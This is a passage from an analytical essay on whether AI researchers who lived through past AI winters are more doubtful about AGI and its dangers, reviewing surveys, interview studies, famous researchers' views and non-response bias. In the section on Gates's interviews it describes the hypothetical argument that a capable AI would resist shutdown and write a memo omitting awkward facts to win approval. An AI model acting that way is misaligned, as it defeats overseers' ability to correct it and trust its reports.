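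This group's date for an even chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. Since three years had passed, the wait had grown from 46 years to 57. One could take this as a sign that researchers become more doubtful with experience, but the two question formats gave opposite results:

| Question | People | Median in 2016 | Median in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many years until HLMI has a 50% chance? | 27 | 47 | 40 |
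| How likely is HLMI within 40 years? | 22 | 22% | 10% |

The people who named years had, if anything, become slightly more optimistic, but the 22 who gave probabilities had become clearly more doubtful. The change for the whole group was not statistically significant, so I would not treat it as strong evidence in either direction.

The people who replied in 2019 weren't veterans. They had started their doctorates in 2006 or 2007 on average, long after the second AI winter as it is usually dated. Even a solid result would therefore have described how people change in mid-career during a boom.

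### Language researchers and the next winter

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT's release. Of the 480 people who completed it, they analysed the 327 who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. This group had plenty of senior people to compare with junior ones, as 41% were faculty or senior managers, 23% were junior professionals and 33% were doctoral students.

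Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements. The team left AGI undefined and told people to use the definition they thought the field should adopt.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% |
| Recent work on large models is a significant step towards AGI | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% |
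| An "NLP winter" will come within 10 years | 30% |
| An "NLP winter" will come within 30 years | 62% |

The 36% may understate how many respondents were worried, because some objected that all-out nuclear war was too strong a comparison and said they would have agreed with a milder statement.

Michael and colleagues calculated how strongly each answer correlated with membership of each demographic group. They plotted all the results but gave figures only for the ten strongest, which involve gender, employer, location and minority status, but not career stage. The weakest of these correlations is 0.19, so any correlation with career stage must be about that size or smaller.

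We can roughly convert this limit into percentage points. If 41% of respondents are senior and 36% of all respondents think a catastrophe plausible, a correlation of 0.19 corresponds to a gap of:

0.19 × √(0.36 × 0.64) ÷ √(0.41 × 0.59) ≈ 0.19, or 19 points

The limit is about the same for the two statements on AGI. So if a third of senior researchers thought a catastrophe plausible, the share among junior researchers was probably no higher than the low fifties. That rules out a sharp generational split, in which senior researchers dismiss the danger and junior researchers fear it. A gap of ten points is still possible, because it would produce a correlation of only about 0.10, and a correlation had to exceed 0.11 to be statistically significant in this survey.

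The survey defined an NLP winter as a fall of at least 50% from the peak in funding and job opportunities. Its statements about such a winter are the most relevant to whether veterans learned from past AI winters to distrust booms. If they did, they should expect another crash more often than newcomers do. The same limit applies here, so senior researchers can't have differed from the rest by much more than 19 points.

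However, few respondents can have remembered a winter, since only a fifth had first published in NLP before 2009, and the earliest in 1985. Someone could also expect an NLP winter without doubting AI, for example if they thought NLP jobs would disappear because the technology had worked. Some respondents pointed out that NLP might stop being a separate field, and Michael and colleagues suggest that others may have expected a few rich companies to monopolise progress.

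When the team looked for clusters of opinions, they did find a link with one measure of seniority. People with at least 21 publications were more likely to share a set of views that the team labelled "Jaded Empiricism". The main views in this cluster were that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value, that research on explaining models is on the wrong track, and that building systems to predict people's psychological traits isn't inherently unethical. None of the main views concerned AGI or catastrophe. The cluster accounts for only 4% of the variation in answers, but it suggests that prolific researchers may be more sceptical about their colleagues' papers than about AGI.

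### Familiarity with safety ideas

Generations could also differ in what they have read. Field asked 111 people how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of the term. Those who knew it better were somewhat less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated.

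The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The contrast was larger for scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people). Of those who knew this idea well, 15% agreed that we can always turn an AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

As with prior thought in the ESPAI, the influence could run either way. Familiarity and worry may also go together because of respondents' jobs. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), these were the average answers:

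| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The safety researchers' answers differed greatly from everyone else's, but there were very few of them. All their published averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were only seven. Most came through a single AI safety fellowship programme in Cambridge. Academics and industry researchers, who made up most of the sample, differed from each other much less.

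If familiarity does make people more worried, it could create a generation gap unrelated to the AI winters. Some of these ideas are too recent for researchers who trained in the 1980s to have met them as students. For example, the paper introducing coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to build AI that does what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, dates from 2004. But familiarity with AI safety had no significant effect on timelines in the 2019 survey, so this explanation would fit doubts about risk better than doubts about timelines.

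Field recorded respondents' years of professional experience, their familiarity with safety ideas and their beliefs, so it should be possible to check whether experienced people know less about those ideas and whether that explains any difference in worry. The published analysis doesn't relate experience to beliefs. Doing so would probably reveal little about the effect of the AI winters, because even the academics, the most experienced group, had a median of only about five years.

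The 2019 survey also didn't compare answers by career stage, though it could have. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that 68% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, compared with 47% in the 2016 ESPAI. Part of the increase may come from a new definition, which covered making AI systems more robust and trustworthy in general, a goal that someone who thinks AGI is impossible could easily support. The team's charts compare answers by the country or region where people took their first degree and by whether they worked in universities or companies. The team had also looked up respondents' graduation years and citations, which would have allowed the same charts for career stage. Outside researchers can't make these charts because the team promised respondents privacy and has not released individual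 answers.

### Doubts about current methods

Majorities of researchers doubt that today's methods will lead to AGI. In the best-known example, the AAAI survey of 475 researchers, 76% doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce it. Similar doubts are common in surveys where most respondents are too young to remember an AI winter, although people sometimes attribute the AAAI result to experience because the association is old and has many senior members.

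Only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI. Among the NLP researchers, 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field. These statements differ, and some of Field's respondents will have answered "neutral" instead of disagreeing. Still, it seems that researchers can distrust a claim that more computing power will solve everything without having lived through the collapse of expert systems.

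On average, the NLP researchers also guessed that 47% of their colleagues believed in scaling, nearly three times the real figure. Michael and colleagues suspect that public debate misrepresents what the field thinks. If researchers can be this wrong about colleagues' opinions on their own subject, impressions of what the older generation believes deserve little weight, whether from journalists or from senior figures such as Stuart Russell.

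Researchers can doubt current methods and still worry about AI's dangers. One cluster of opinions among the NLP researchers combined the belief that much research on explaining models is on the wrong track with the belief that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe. A senior researcher who thinks the field has poor foundations might fear AI more for that reason.

In the AAAI survey, 77% of respondents also put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, while 23% preferred direct pursuit. People could hold this priority whether they thought AGI was near or far. Comparing Fellows with ordinary members on these questions would be close to an ideal follow-up to Etzioni's poll, but the widely quoted totals don't separate the two groups.

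### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these surveys, with 4,260 responses from people who had recently posted AI papers online. In June and July 2024, respondents answered the question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3% named existential risk. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or the effect on jobs (7%). The 3% figure seems to support scepticism about AI risk among researchers of every age.

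The 3% depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. They put worries about alignment and control (4%) and human disempowerment (1%) in separate categories. Adding these gives at most about 8%, so it's clear that most researchers were thinking mainly about something else.

But a person's greatest worry doesn't show how likely they think other dangers are. Someone who gives human extinction a 5% chance can still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. In the 2023 ESPAI, more than half of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and both surveys' results could be true of the same people. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for such probabilities, because it treats them as having special knowledge of the future and hides how much they disagree about what matters. Their objection is reasonable, but their own question also hides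 differences, because it counts a mild worry and a grave one equally if each comes first.

They also asked whether AGI is inevitable, and 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The 24% can't be compared with the quarter of AAAI Fellows who said in 2016 that superintelligence would never come, because a person may think AGI is possible and still believe that people could choose not to build it.

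Respondents' main worries did differ with their views on AGI. Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% were most worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. The generational claim implies that veterans would complain about hype, so it would be interesting to know whether they resemble the second group.

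O'Donovan and colleagues didn't test whether worries varied with seniority. They tested for differences by gender, employer, belief that AGI is inevitable, optimism, and whether respondents attributed public mistrust to ignorance. They did report that 71% of respondents had doctorates, but this is a poor guide to career length because it groups someone who graduated in 1985 with someone who graduated in 2023.

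This is a pity, because the sample was large enough to detect small differences. For example, 8% of women were most worried about bias, compared with 4% of men. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of respondents (213 people) had entered the field by the early 1990s. The sampling error on the share of them who think AGI is inevitable would be about 7 points either way, which would be more precise than any published figure for the winter-era cohort.

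Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), in *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts*, surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. The largest group, 41%, was ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits. Another 21% were positive and 10% were sceptical. "Sceptical" here means doubtful about AI's effects on society, so this group may well be more worried about AI than their colleagues, whereas sceptics about AI risk are less worried. O’Donovan and colleagues report that the study examined whether these views were linked to political ideology, deference to scientific authority and news consumption, but they don't list career stage among these factors.

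### Career-stage results compared

The table includes the 2023 ESPAI for comparison. Figures after "±" are 95% intervals.

| Survey and topic | Seniority measure | Direction of difference | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 ESPAI, timelines | Years in field, citations | None detected | Not published |
| 2023 ESPAI, danger | 20 or more years in field | Less worried | About 10 points below all respondents |
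| Zhang and colleagues (2019 survey), timelines | Years since first degree | Slightly earlier dates, not significant | −0.07 ± 0.17 on a log scale |
| Zhang and colleagues (2019 survey), timelines | Citations | Slightly later dates, not significant | +0.08 ± 0.22 on a log scale |
| Zhang and colleagues (2019 survey), priority of AI safety | Graduation year and citations recorded | No comparison in the charts | None given |
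| Michael and colleagues (2022), AGI and catastrophe | Job level | Not printed | At most about 19 points |
| Field (2025), beliefs about AI risk | Years of experience recorded | Not analysed | None given |
| AAAI panel (2025), scaling and AGI | None in the quoted totals | Unknown | Unknown |
| Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), risks and benefits | None among the factors listed | Unknown | Unknown |
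| O’Donovan and colleagues (2024 survey), chief worry | Highest degree recorded | Not analysed | None given |

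## What do interviews add about researchers' reasons?

Survey answers can't show whether researchers who doubt AGI do so because of the AI winters, but an interviewer can ask them. In the main interview studies, researchers mostly gave technical reasons for their doubts, and past failures of AI came up more as an explanation of university culture than as anyone's own reason. But most interviewees were too young to remember a winter. The clearest examples of veterans citing past disappointments come from essays and press interviews, which include only people who wanted to speak.

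### Gates's 97 interviews

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, about nine months before the release of ChatGPT. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 at random from submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and added five on outside recommendation. The invitation asked about the benefits and risks of AI and did not mention AI safety. Gates later wrote on LessWrong that the response rate was very low and had skewed the sample towards friendly people.

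*Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which introduced the first 11 transcripts, describes paid conversations of 40 to 60 minutes in which Gates laid out reasons to worry about long-term risks, so Gates was not a neutral questioner. Gates had individually picked five of those 11 people, who were generally more senior researchers. Five or six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 interviewees to ask whether the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said yes.

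Gates first asked whether AI would ever be general enough to do the work of a scientist or a chief executive, and if so when. At some point in the conversation, 73 people (75%) said it would. Of those, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later still, while 28% gave a very wide range. (Some people gave more than one answer.)

Gates then put two arguments about danger, using the example of an AI chief executive:

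- The alignment argument: a highly intelligent system won't pursue exactly what its designers intended, and this is dangerous. An AI told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone might follow the instruction in a way nobody wanted, because people can't yet turn their values into precise goals.
- The instrumental incentives argument: such a system will have reason to stop people from shutting it down, since it can't reach its goal once it is off. If it needs human approval, it might write a memo that leaves out the awkward facts.

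| Argument | Accepted it at some point | Rejected it at some point | Gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 55 | 58 | 95 |
| Instrumental incentives | 55 | 51 | 91 |

The figures in each row add up to more than the number who answered because many people did both. For the alignment argument, at least 18 people must have accepted it at one point and rejected it at another:

55 + 58 − 95 = 18

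Gates counted anyone who ever accepted an argument as accepting it, and by that count 58% accepted the alignment argument. If we exclude people who also rejected it at some point, the share is at most 39%. In a survey, the 18 people who did both would have had to tick one box, and their answer would have depended on which part of the argument they had in mind.

The coding was also fairly loose. One person who had not done the interviews assigned most of the tags used to categorise the answers. Gates corrected some of the tags but did not check them all.

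#### Answers by experience

The interviewees had a median age of about 30, and only three were full professors. Of those who had started a doctorate, half had done so within the previous six years. The earliest doctorate began in about 1993, so hardly any of the 97 interviewees can have worked through the second AI winter. Their interviews can show whether younger researchers had adopted the AI winters as an argument, but they show very little about what veterans think.

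The differences by experience mostly went against the generational claim. People who had started their doctorates longer ago were somewhat more likely to say that AGI would happen (a correlation of 0.24). Gates saw little pattern by age. People who accepted the arguments about danger or who expected AGI sooner tended to have a higher h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written.

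Senior researchers were also more likely to have heard of AI alignment. At least among people who trained after the 1980s, this result does not support the explanation that veterans are less worried because they know less about safety ideas.

I wouldn't lean on any of these correlations, because Gates's analysis tested more than 360 of them. At the usual threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce about:

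0.05 × 360 = 18 "significant" results

It produced 17.

#### Reasons for doubt

People who thought AGI would never happen most often said that they couldn't see current progress leading to it. Those who rejected the alignment argument said, among other things, that developers would solve such problems in the normal course of their work, that testing would catch failures before release, or that people have alignment problems too. The most common replies to the instrumental incentives argument were that nobody would design the system's goals that way and that humans or other AI systems would monitor it. A first-year doctoral student could give any of these reasons, because none requires knowledge of earlier setbacks in AI, such as the Lighthill report or the decline of expert systems.

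Complaints about hype are closer to what the generational claim predicts. Gates asked some interviewees what they would like their colleagues to believe about AI. Of the 41 who answered, 13 said that AI was overhyped, and 18 wanted colleagues to care more about ethics or safety.

Of the 97 researchers, 83 agreed to publish their anonymised transcripts, so anyone could count how many mention the AI winters. The count would need some care, because Gates may have raised the subject and the researcher may have disagreed. In *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22*, Gates brought up AI's past booms and busts and suggested that deep learning might have a bust too. The interviewee, a computational neuroscientist, disagreed, saying it would be "a very long time before people get tired of AI" because even basic AI had so many untapped uses.

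This person was nonetheless very doubtful about AGI and put it more than 50 years away, for technical reasons. They argued that progress that looks exponential could be the start of a curve that later flattens out. Researchers didn't understand what their systems had learned, and small changes to an image could still make a vision system give absurd answers. Companies paid for small gains over their rivals, so few people worked on understanding the systems, and the field might be stuck in ten years' time. This is close to predicting another AI winter, but the interviewee didn't mention any earlier one.

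The same researcher said "I completely agree" when asked about the alignment argument. Like Hinton in 2015, they thought AGI was far off but still dangerous.

### Laboratories and universities in 2025

The winters do appear, though indirectly, in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about AI that does AI research and whether it could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI, which builds still better AI even faster, until the process no longer needs people.

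They invited 182 people, and 25 (14%) took part. Seven had written relevant papers, eight came from conference workshops, and ten came through personal networks or other participants' recommendations. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed a list of 14 questions. Field alone drew up the categories for the answers, and the team used the language model Claude to sort participants by position for the charts. They did not calculate how often a second human coder would have agreed.

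Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself in this way. Many more doubted that growth would be explosive, and 16 transcripts contain technical reasons for doubt. Participants pointed to limited computing power and data, and many thought that coming up with good research ideas would be harder for AI than carrying them out.

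Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies, who mostly saw a clear path to automated research. If the academics had also been older, this might look like support for the generational claim. But most of them were junior:

| Employer | Professors | Postdocs | PhD students | Research scientists | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI company | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
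| Formerly at a leading AI company | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| University | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Other industry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-profit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All 11 people with experience at a leading company have the same job title, which could describe someone a year out of a doctorate or someone with a 30-year career. All the professors, postdocs and students are at universities. So we can't compare senior and junior people within the companies, or people of the same rank at companies and universities. We can only compare three professors with six junior academics, and those groups are far too small to show anything.

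The quotations don't fit the generational claim. One professor expected AI to keep improving by searching through possible designs for itself, and said of PhD students' work, "I don't see any obstacle to automating them". A professor in China thought that people would become the bottleneck in AI research and that companies would then try to remove them. A PhD student, by contrast, argued that current language models couldn't produce ideas that change the direction of a field.

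#### A culture of scepticism

Field and colleagues write that academics described their environment as sceptical, "shaped by decades of unfulfilled AI promises" and by a peer review system that rewards criticism. This is the nearest any of these studies comes to giving the AI winters as a reason. But the phrase is Field and colleagues' summary, and none of the quotations printed with it mentions a broken promise. The professor who saw no obstacle to automating students' work said that scepticism was "a cultural thing in academia", where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. A PhD student said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A researcher at one of the companies thought academics feared losing funding if they discussed it.

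These remarks fit Nils Nilsson's complaint about respectability, and younger academics may have inherited their caution from people who remembered the AI winters. But peer review would make academics critical even without those winters, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the interviews.

Researchers at the companies also appealed to experience, in their case of seeing doubts about progress proved wrong. One former employee remembered the arguments people had made two and four years earlier for why progress would stall, and said they had "just turned out to be false". Someone who has seen this happen learns to distrust new doubts. The generational claim attributes the same kind of reasoning to veterans, who are said to distrust promises because they have watched earlier ones fail.

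Participants also offered less flattering explanations. Some at the companies said that strong believers tend to leave universities to join the companies, so they may be attracting optimists rather than making researchers optimistic. Sceptics pointed out that the companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to please investors.

### Veterans who signed the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper written for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly all the early signatories from MIT. Their 143 emails led to 37 contributions,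 of which 21 were interviews and 16 were written responses to a form.

Almost everyone in the study had signed a letter about the dangers of AI, so the study can't show how common worry is among veteran researchers. It is more useful for understanding their reasons, because it quotes several people whose careers go back to the second AI winter or earlier. Their worries came out of long experience, but none of the published quotations mentions an AI winter.

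Andrew Barto, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, recalled that in the early days he found it exciting when a system did something unexpected. Such surprises seemed less attractive once the public was using these systems. "We did things in the lab, and it wasn't a product," he said. He also worried that people can't foresee what a system will do to achieve the goal they have written down for it, which is close to the alignment argument that Gates put to researchers. Barto's experience seems to have made him more worried about powerful AI.

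Alan Winfield, a semi-retired professor who co-founded the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, called the release of poorly understood systems "bad engineering" and asked people to imagine running a railway that way. Alessandro Saffiotti, who had worked in AI for more than 30 years, said people were building systems too complex for them to understand or control, and called this extremely dangerous. Benjamin Kuipers, who had stressed "unknown unknowns" when Müller and Bostrom asked him to predict a date, worried that competition between companies would damage the trust that society depends on.

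Moshe Vardi of Rice University is harder to classify. He told Struckman and Kupiec that he disagreed with almost every line of the letter he had signed. "Doomsday is not upon us," he said, without ruling out that it might come later. He worried about misinformation, fraud and job losses, and he was one of three people who raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons. That comparison suggests he is concerned about AI, though he might well look unconcerned in a survey about extinction.

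His priorities were common among the signatories. Struckman and Kupiec wrote in their summary for Communications of the ACM that many interviewees were not primarily concerned about existential risk. A count of eminent signatories would therefore overstate how many senior researchers feared extinction, much as the headline on Etzioni's article overstated how many did not fear it.

One signatory did complain about hype, but his distrust of it was a reason for concern about AI. Chuck Anderson, a professor of machine learning at Colorado State University, said that poorly reviewed papers and the popular press had given people a false idea of what AI can do. He thought this had also led them to neglect its potential for harm.

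### Ford's book of interviews

Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) collects interviews with 23 prominent people in AI, including Hinton, Russell, Brooks, LeCun and Etzioni. Ford chose them for their standing and held long, open conversations with each, so the book has no sampling method or coding to assess. However, he asked everyone for the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. The 18 who answered gave an average of 2099.

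That is decades later than the even-chance dates in the surveys of the time. The gap may not mean that eminent researchers were more doubtful, because a few very late dates can raise an average a lot, and half of the answers were 2088 or earlier. Sixteen of the 18 answered anonymously, so readers can't compare the answers of older and younger interviewees.

The two interviewees who let Ford print their names gave the earliest and latest dates in the book, although both were working in AI before the expert systems market collapsed. The inventor Ray Kurzweil said 2029 and the roboticist Rodney Brooks said 2200.

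### Hinton, Russell, Brooks and LeCun

People who argue about the older generation's views usually do so by naming names. Hinton and Russell are the standard examples of worried veterans, and Brooks and Yann LeCun of sceptical ones. All four were in the field by the late 1980s:

| Researcher | Doctorate | Earlier view | More recent statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 1978 | AI no sooner than 2070, and hard to control (2015) | AGI probably in 5 to 20 years (August 2025) |
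| Stuart Russell | 1986 | Superintelligence more than 25 years away, but a serious risk (2016) | Signed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now (October 2025) |
| Rodney Brooks | 1981 | Even chance of AGI by 2200 (2018) | Today's humanoid robots won't learn dexterity (September 2025) |
| Yann LeCun | 1987 | Unworried about AI risk (2015) | Language models are a dead end for superintelligence (January 2026) |

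Hinton also signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

Some veterans do reason as the generational claim says they do. Brooks most clearly gives the AI winters as a reason. In January 2024, in his yearly review of his own predictions, he compared the excitement about language models with earlier hype cycles in AI and warned that another AI winter might be close. Robin Hanson, who said he had learned his lesson, and Roger Schank, who admitted in 1984 that his ten-year forecast had failed, had earlier reasoned in much the same way.

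LeCun's scepticism is different because he believes that machines will eventually match human intelligence but doubts that language models will get there. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that uses another approach. People often count him as a sceptic about AGI, which is a mistake, since he doubts only the method. He does reject the idea of AI as a threat to humanity, which he told The Wall Street Journal in October 2024 was "complete B.S."

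LeCun and Hinton disagree sharply about the danger of AI, although they share a research area and much of their history. LeCun worked in Hinton's group in Toronto in the late 1980s, both kept working on neural networks when most of the field had given up on them, and they shared the 2018 Turing Award for that work. Hinton also saw the first AI winter up close, as a doctoral student at Edinburgh when Lighthill's report came out in 1973.

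#### What a few famous cases can show

The usual claim is that researchers who worked through an AI winter tend to be more doubtful about the dangers of AGI, and a list of names can't settle whether that is true. Hinton's example disproves only the stricter claim that all of them doubt the dangers, which hardly anyone would defend.

The table above has two people on each side because people usually present these four as opposing pairs, so we can't infer from the even split how many of their generation are sceptical about AI risk. If 60% of 1,000 winter-era researchers were sceptical, the other 400 could still fill any list of worried veterans, and if only 40% were, a journalist could still easily find four sceptics. Famous cases are also a poor sample because newspapers are more likely to interview someone who fears extinction or calls the fear nonsense than someone who isn't sure.

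A researcher's change of mind can be more informative than a fixed opinion. Between 2015 and 2023, Hinton moved his estimated date for AGI decades earlier. He had lived through the same AI winters at both times, so they can't explain the change. They might have made him slower to change his mind, but nobody can check this from one person's life.

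## How far do non-response and sampling limit the answer?

Surveys avoid the problem of relying on famous names by inviting everyone on a list, called the sampling frame, or a random sample of them. But the list may include few veterans, and those who reply may think differently from those who don't. In the 2023 ESPAI, non-response alone could account for the ten-point gap in worry between the longest-serving researchers and everyone else, or the true gap could be twice as large.

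### Who is on the list

| Survey | People invited | Length of career | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni, 2016 | AAAI Fellows | At least 54% of those invited became Fellows by 2003 | 80 of 193 (41%) |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Four groups, one of them the 100 most cited AI authors | Most cited authors older than the average academic | 170 of 549 (31%) |
| ESPAI, 2016 | Authors at two conferences in 2015 | Median of six years | 352 of 1,634 (22%) |
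| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at two conferences in 2018 | First degree in 2009, on average | 524 of 2,652 (20%) |
| ESPAI, 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022 | Median of five years in main area | 2,778 of 18,459 (15%) |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Authors of AI papers posted online from 2020 to early 2024 | 71% have doctorates | 7,595 of 99,516 (8%) |

Besides retired researchers, the ESPAI misses many who publish only occasionally. Someone who published at its six venues every other year had about an even chance of being invited in 2023. Professors who run large groups were much more likely to be invited, because their names go on their students' papers. So the veterans invited are mostly people who are still productive in the parts of AI that grew.

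The choice of venues also limits whom the ESPAI reaches. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that the survey still left out the leading conferences on AI and ethics. The survey also misses company employees who don't publish.

Nobody has reported how many of the 18,459 people had entered the field by the early 1990s. If it were 2%, a hypothetical figure, replies from all 370 or so would solve the problem of small numbers, but the sample would still include only active authors.

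Etzioni's list has the opposite problem, since almost everyone on it was senior, whether or not they still published. Using the researchers in the ESPAI's sample as the missing newcomers doesn't solve this, because the two lists differ in honours, research area and probably nationality as well as in age.

Pollsters can often correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting it, but they need to know the make-up of the population. If people over 60 make up 10% of a population but only 5% of the replies, each of their answers counts double. Pew Research Center (2025) left its survey of 1,013 AI experts in the United States unweighted because no definitive figures exist for that group, and it warned that the results represent only the experts who replied. A new poll of AAAI Fellows, however, could weight its answers by seniority, because the public list of Fellows gives everyone's year of election.

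### How much a response rate tells us

The table's 8% response rate for the 2024 survey is generous because O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London calculated it from the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 finished (5.3% of those invited), and the team analysed 4,260 responses (4.3%), which is why AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%. The 2023 ESPAI's response rate was more than twice as high by any of these measures. Of the people with working addresses, about 18% opened the survey, 15% answered at least one question and 14% finished. O'Donovan and colleagues did not pay participants, and they acknowledge that people interested in such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

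Müller and Bostrom's 31% response rate is an average of very different groups, from 10% in the Greek association to 65% among AGI conference attendees, who were also the least typical of AI researchers. The two groups with the highest response rates came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, so those people knew who was asking.

Whether a 15% response rate is low depends on the standard. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. A critic who posts as "lilly" replied to AI Impacts on the Effective Altruism Forum that leading medical journals want more than 60%. The Fellows poll's response rate was also below that level.

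The response rate is only half of the calculation, though. The error that non-response causes in a percentage is:

share of people who didn't reply × (percentage among those who replied − percentage among those who didn't)

If people who replied were 10 percentage points more likely to hold some view than people who didn't, the error would be about 6 points for the Fellows, 8.5 points for the 2023 ESPAI and 9.6 points for the London survey. The Fellows' much higher response rate therefore reduces the error less than one might expect. The size of the difference between the two groups matters more, and it can't be worked out from the response rate.

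### The widest possible limits

Etzioni's 25% for "never" comes from 20 of the 80 Fellows who replied. The other 113 could have said anything. If none of them would have answered "never", the share among all the invited Fellows is:

20 ÷ 193 ≈ 10%

If all of them would have:

(20 + 113) ÷ 193 ≈ 69%

By the same method, between 38% and 97% of the invited Fellows thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come. Etzioni reported 92.5% among those who responded. Without an assumption about the Fellows who didn't respond, we can't say that most of those invited held that view.

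In the 2023 ESPAI, 38% of the 2,704 people who answered the question about long-run outcomes, or about 1,030, gave extremely bad ones at least a 10% chance. The survey team had written to 18,459 working addresses, which leaves 15,755 people with unknown views:

1,030 ÷ 18,459 ≈ 6%

(1,030 + 15,755) ÷ 18,459 ≈ 91%

The figures at either end are not credible, because they require every non-respondent to hold the same view. A more useful assumption is that people with a particular view were somewhat more or less likely to reply than everyone else. One commenter on the AI Impacts forum post tried this, supposing that 40% of respondents were worried. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as others, the true figure would be about 20%. The commenter thought an effect that large was implausible, because response rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of about 1.5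 at most.

The next table applies smaller effects to both surveys. For the "twice as likely" figure, for example, we count each reply from someone with the view as half a reply.

| People with the view were | Fellows answering "never" | ESPAI authors giving at least 10% to extremely bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely to reply | 40% | 55% |
| Two-thirds as likely | 33% | 48% |
| Equally likely (as published) | 25% | 38% |
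| 1.5 times as likely | 18% | 29% |
| Twice as likely | 14% | 23% |

On these assumptions, a substantial minority of ESPAI authors took the danger seriously, and at least one Fellow in seven thought superintelligence would never come. These findings are useful for describing each group but not for comparing the Fellows with other researchers, because the other surveys also had non-respondents. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 4.1% of respondents said the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%, but the share could be anywhere from 1% to 70% once non-respondents are included.

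### How silence can create or hide a seniority gap

If veterans simply reply less often than newcomers, the survey has too few veterans but still describes each group correctly. The comparison becomes misleading when people's opinions affect whether they reply, and this effect differs between veterans and newcomers. In an example with invented numbers, a survey invites 1,000 veterans and 10,000 newcomers. Among the newcomers, 40% are worried about AI, and the response rate is 15% whether or not they are worried.

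| Invented case | Veterans who are really worried | Worried veterans who reply | Other veterans who reply | Veterans who look worried in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans reply less, whatever their view | 25% | 8% | 8% | 25% |
| Worried veterans stay away | 40% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Unworried veterans stay away | 25% | 16% | 8% | 40% |

The first two cases produce identical data, with replies from 20 worried veterans and 60 others. In both, the survey shows a 15-point gap between veterans and newcomers, but the gap is real only in the first. In the third case, the real gap is 15 points, but the survey shows none.

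An effect much smaller than these would be enough to explain the real ESPAI result. Among people with 20 or more years in their field, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all participants. Suppose that the 58% is correct but that worried veterans were only two-thirds as likely to reply as other veterans. For every 100 veterans who replied, we would then need to count the 48 worried ones as 72:

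48 ÷ ⅔ = 72

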